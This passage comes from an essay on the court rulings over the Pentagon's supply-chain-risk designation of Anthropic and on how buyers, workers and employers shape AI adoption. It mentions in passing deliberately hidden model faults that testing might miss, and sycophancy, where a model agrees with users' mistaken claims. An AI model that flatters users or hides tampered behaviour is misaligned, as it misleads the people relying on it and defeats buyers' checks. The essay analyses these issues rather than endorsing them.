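| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
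| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and given it no fair chance to respond. She said the department could choose any AI supplier, but ruled that it was unlawful to go beyond ending the contract and try to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business.

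The appeals court considered a broader law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system would not respond when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

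Her objection applies beyond this case because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, almost any developer could be designated a supply chain risk if a department disliked those refusals. The majority would reply that a secretary must still show that the finding of risk is reasonable and that no milder measure would work. How much this protects developers depends on how closely judges examine the secretary's case. The California court found that the record did not discuss which milder measures the department had considered, while the appeals court accepted that none was available.

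The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the broader measures. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

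Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider prohibition than the two limits in the court record. The article also reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

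### Do buyers change the models or only the sales?

The dispute shows that buyers affect which models sell. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which was not involved in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic made that estimate in a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, but the government did not rebut it.

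There is less evidence that buyers change training. The best example is Claude Gov, a separate set of models that Anthropic developed for a customer whose needs differed from the public's. The CDC's complaint also led the supplier to change what the customer could do with the model. In both cases the supplier adapted a product for one buyer, and neither case shows that the buyer changed the model everyone else uses. Anthropic kept the two remaining limits and gave up the sale.

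The neutrality order is harder to assess. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models on the company's own measure of political bias. But OpenAI released GPT-5 only 15 days after Trump signed the order, too soon for it to have shaped much of the training. A better test would put the same political questions to models released before and after the order, both from companies that sell to the government and from companies that don't. If only the models from government suppliers changed, purchasing rules would be the most likely reason.

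Sales can still influence training indirectly, because revenue pays for the next model. A buyer as large as the Pentagon may also persuade a company to loosen its limits before negotiations start, which would leave no public record. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Companies hoping for the same contracts will have noticed what happened to Anthropic after it raised them.

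### What workers want and what employers buy

Companies can also buy AI that their staff would not have chosen. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 of their work tasks. Workers were positive about having AI automate 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. AI experts separately judged how well current systems could do each task.

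The researchers then matched the tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a Californian investor, and found that 41% of the matches concerned tasks that workers did not much want automated. Workers were not positive about automating 53.9% of the tasks, so around half of the matches might have fallen in this group if start-ups had chosen tasks at random. Investment may therefore follow workers' wishes slightly, though much less closely than it could.

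Workers' wishes are also an imperfect guide to what is good for a business or its customers. Workers may want to keep a task because they enjoy it or it protects their job, and may want to hand over to AI a task that needs human judgement. Still, people who do a task every day know where mistakes happen, and a buyer who never asks them misses out on that knowledge.

Some staff respond by using their own tools. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own. Microsoft sells AI to employers, so it benefits if unapproved tools look like an urgent problem. Many of these people may have had no official tool to reject. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a small study from a group at MIT, found that about 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while staff at over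 90% used personal ones.

In one example from the MIT study, a law firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts, but one of its lawyers kept going back to ChatGPT because she could steer it and got better results. Her choice gives the firm useful evidence about the product. It may also put clients' documents on servers the firm has never checked, and she can't see that risk as easily as a poor summary.

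When managers make AI compulsory, high use no longer shows that a tool is good. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. A mandate can help people who would have liked a tool but never tried it. But it can also lead people to use tools they dislike, so a purchasing office that renews contracts based on usage figures may keep tools that employees use only because they have to.

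### What expert buyers can do

The best argument for leaving the choice to institutions is that they can test much more than individuals can. If a model makes a serious mistake on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing at least one mistake in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Someone who tries ten prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in a hundred prompts, while a buyer who runs 300 has about a 95% chance. The Pentagon uses this advantage. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests.

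Testing could miss the kind of tampering the department fears. A fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts has about a 3% chance of showing up in a test of 300, and a deliberately hidden one might appear only in circumstances that no tester thought of. This is the best technical reason to care whether a supplier is trustworthy. However, it applies to every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

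Institutions can also bargain. The Pentagon obtained looser terms than other customers well before the dispute, and a large company can insist on advance notice of updates or on keeping its data out of training, while a single subscriber cannot. These powers serve end users only if the buyer cares about the same things they do, and some buyers rely on published benchmark scores or take whatever comes with their office software.

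Sycophancy is a fault that an expert buyer could catch but might never look for. A company could easily run a few hundred prompts containing mistaken claims and count how often each model agrees. Staff ratings from a short trial would not replace this test, since many people prefer the model that agrees with them. But the ratings would reveal other problems, such as slow answers or a poor fit with the job, and a company can collect them before signing a contract.
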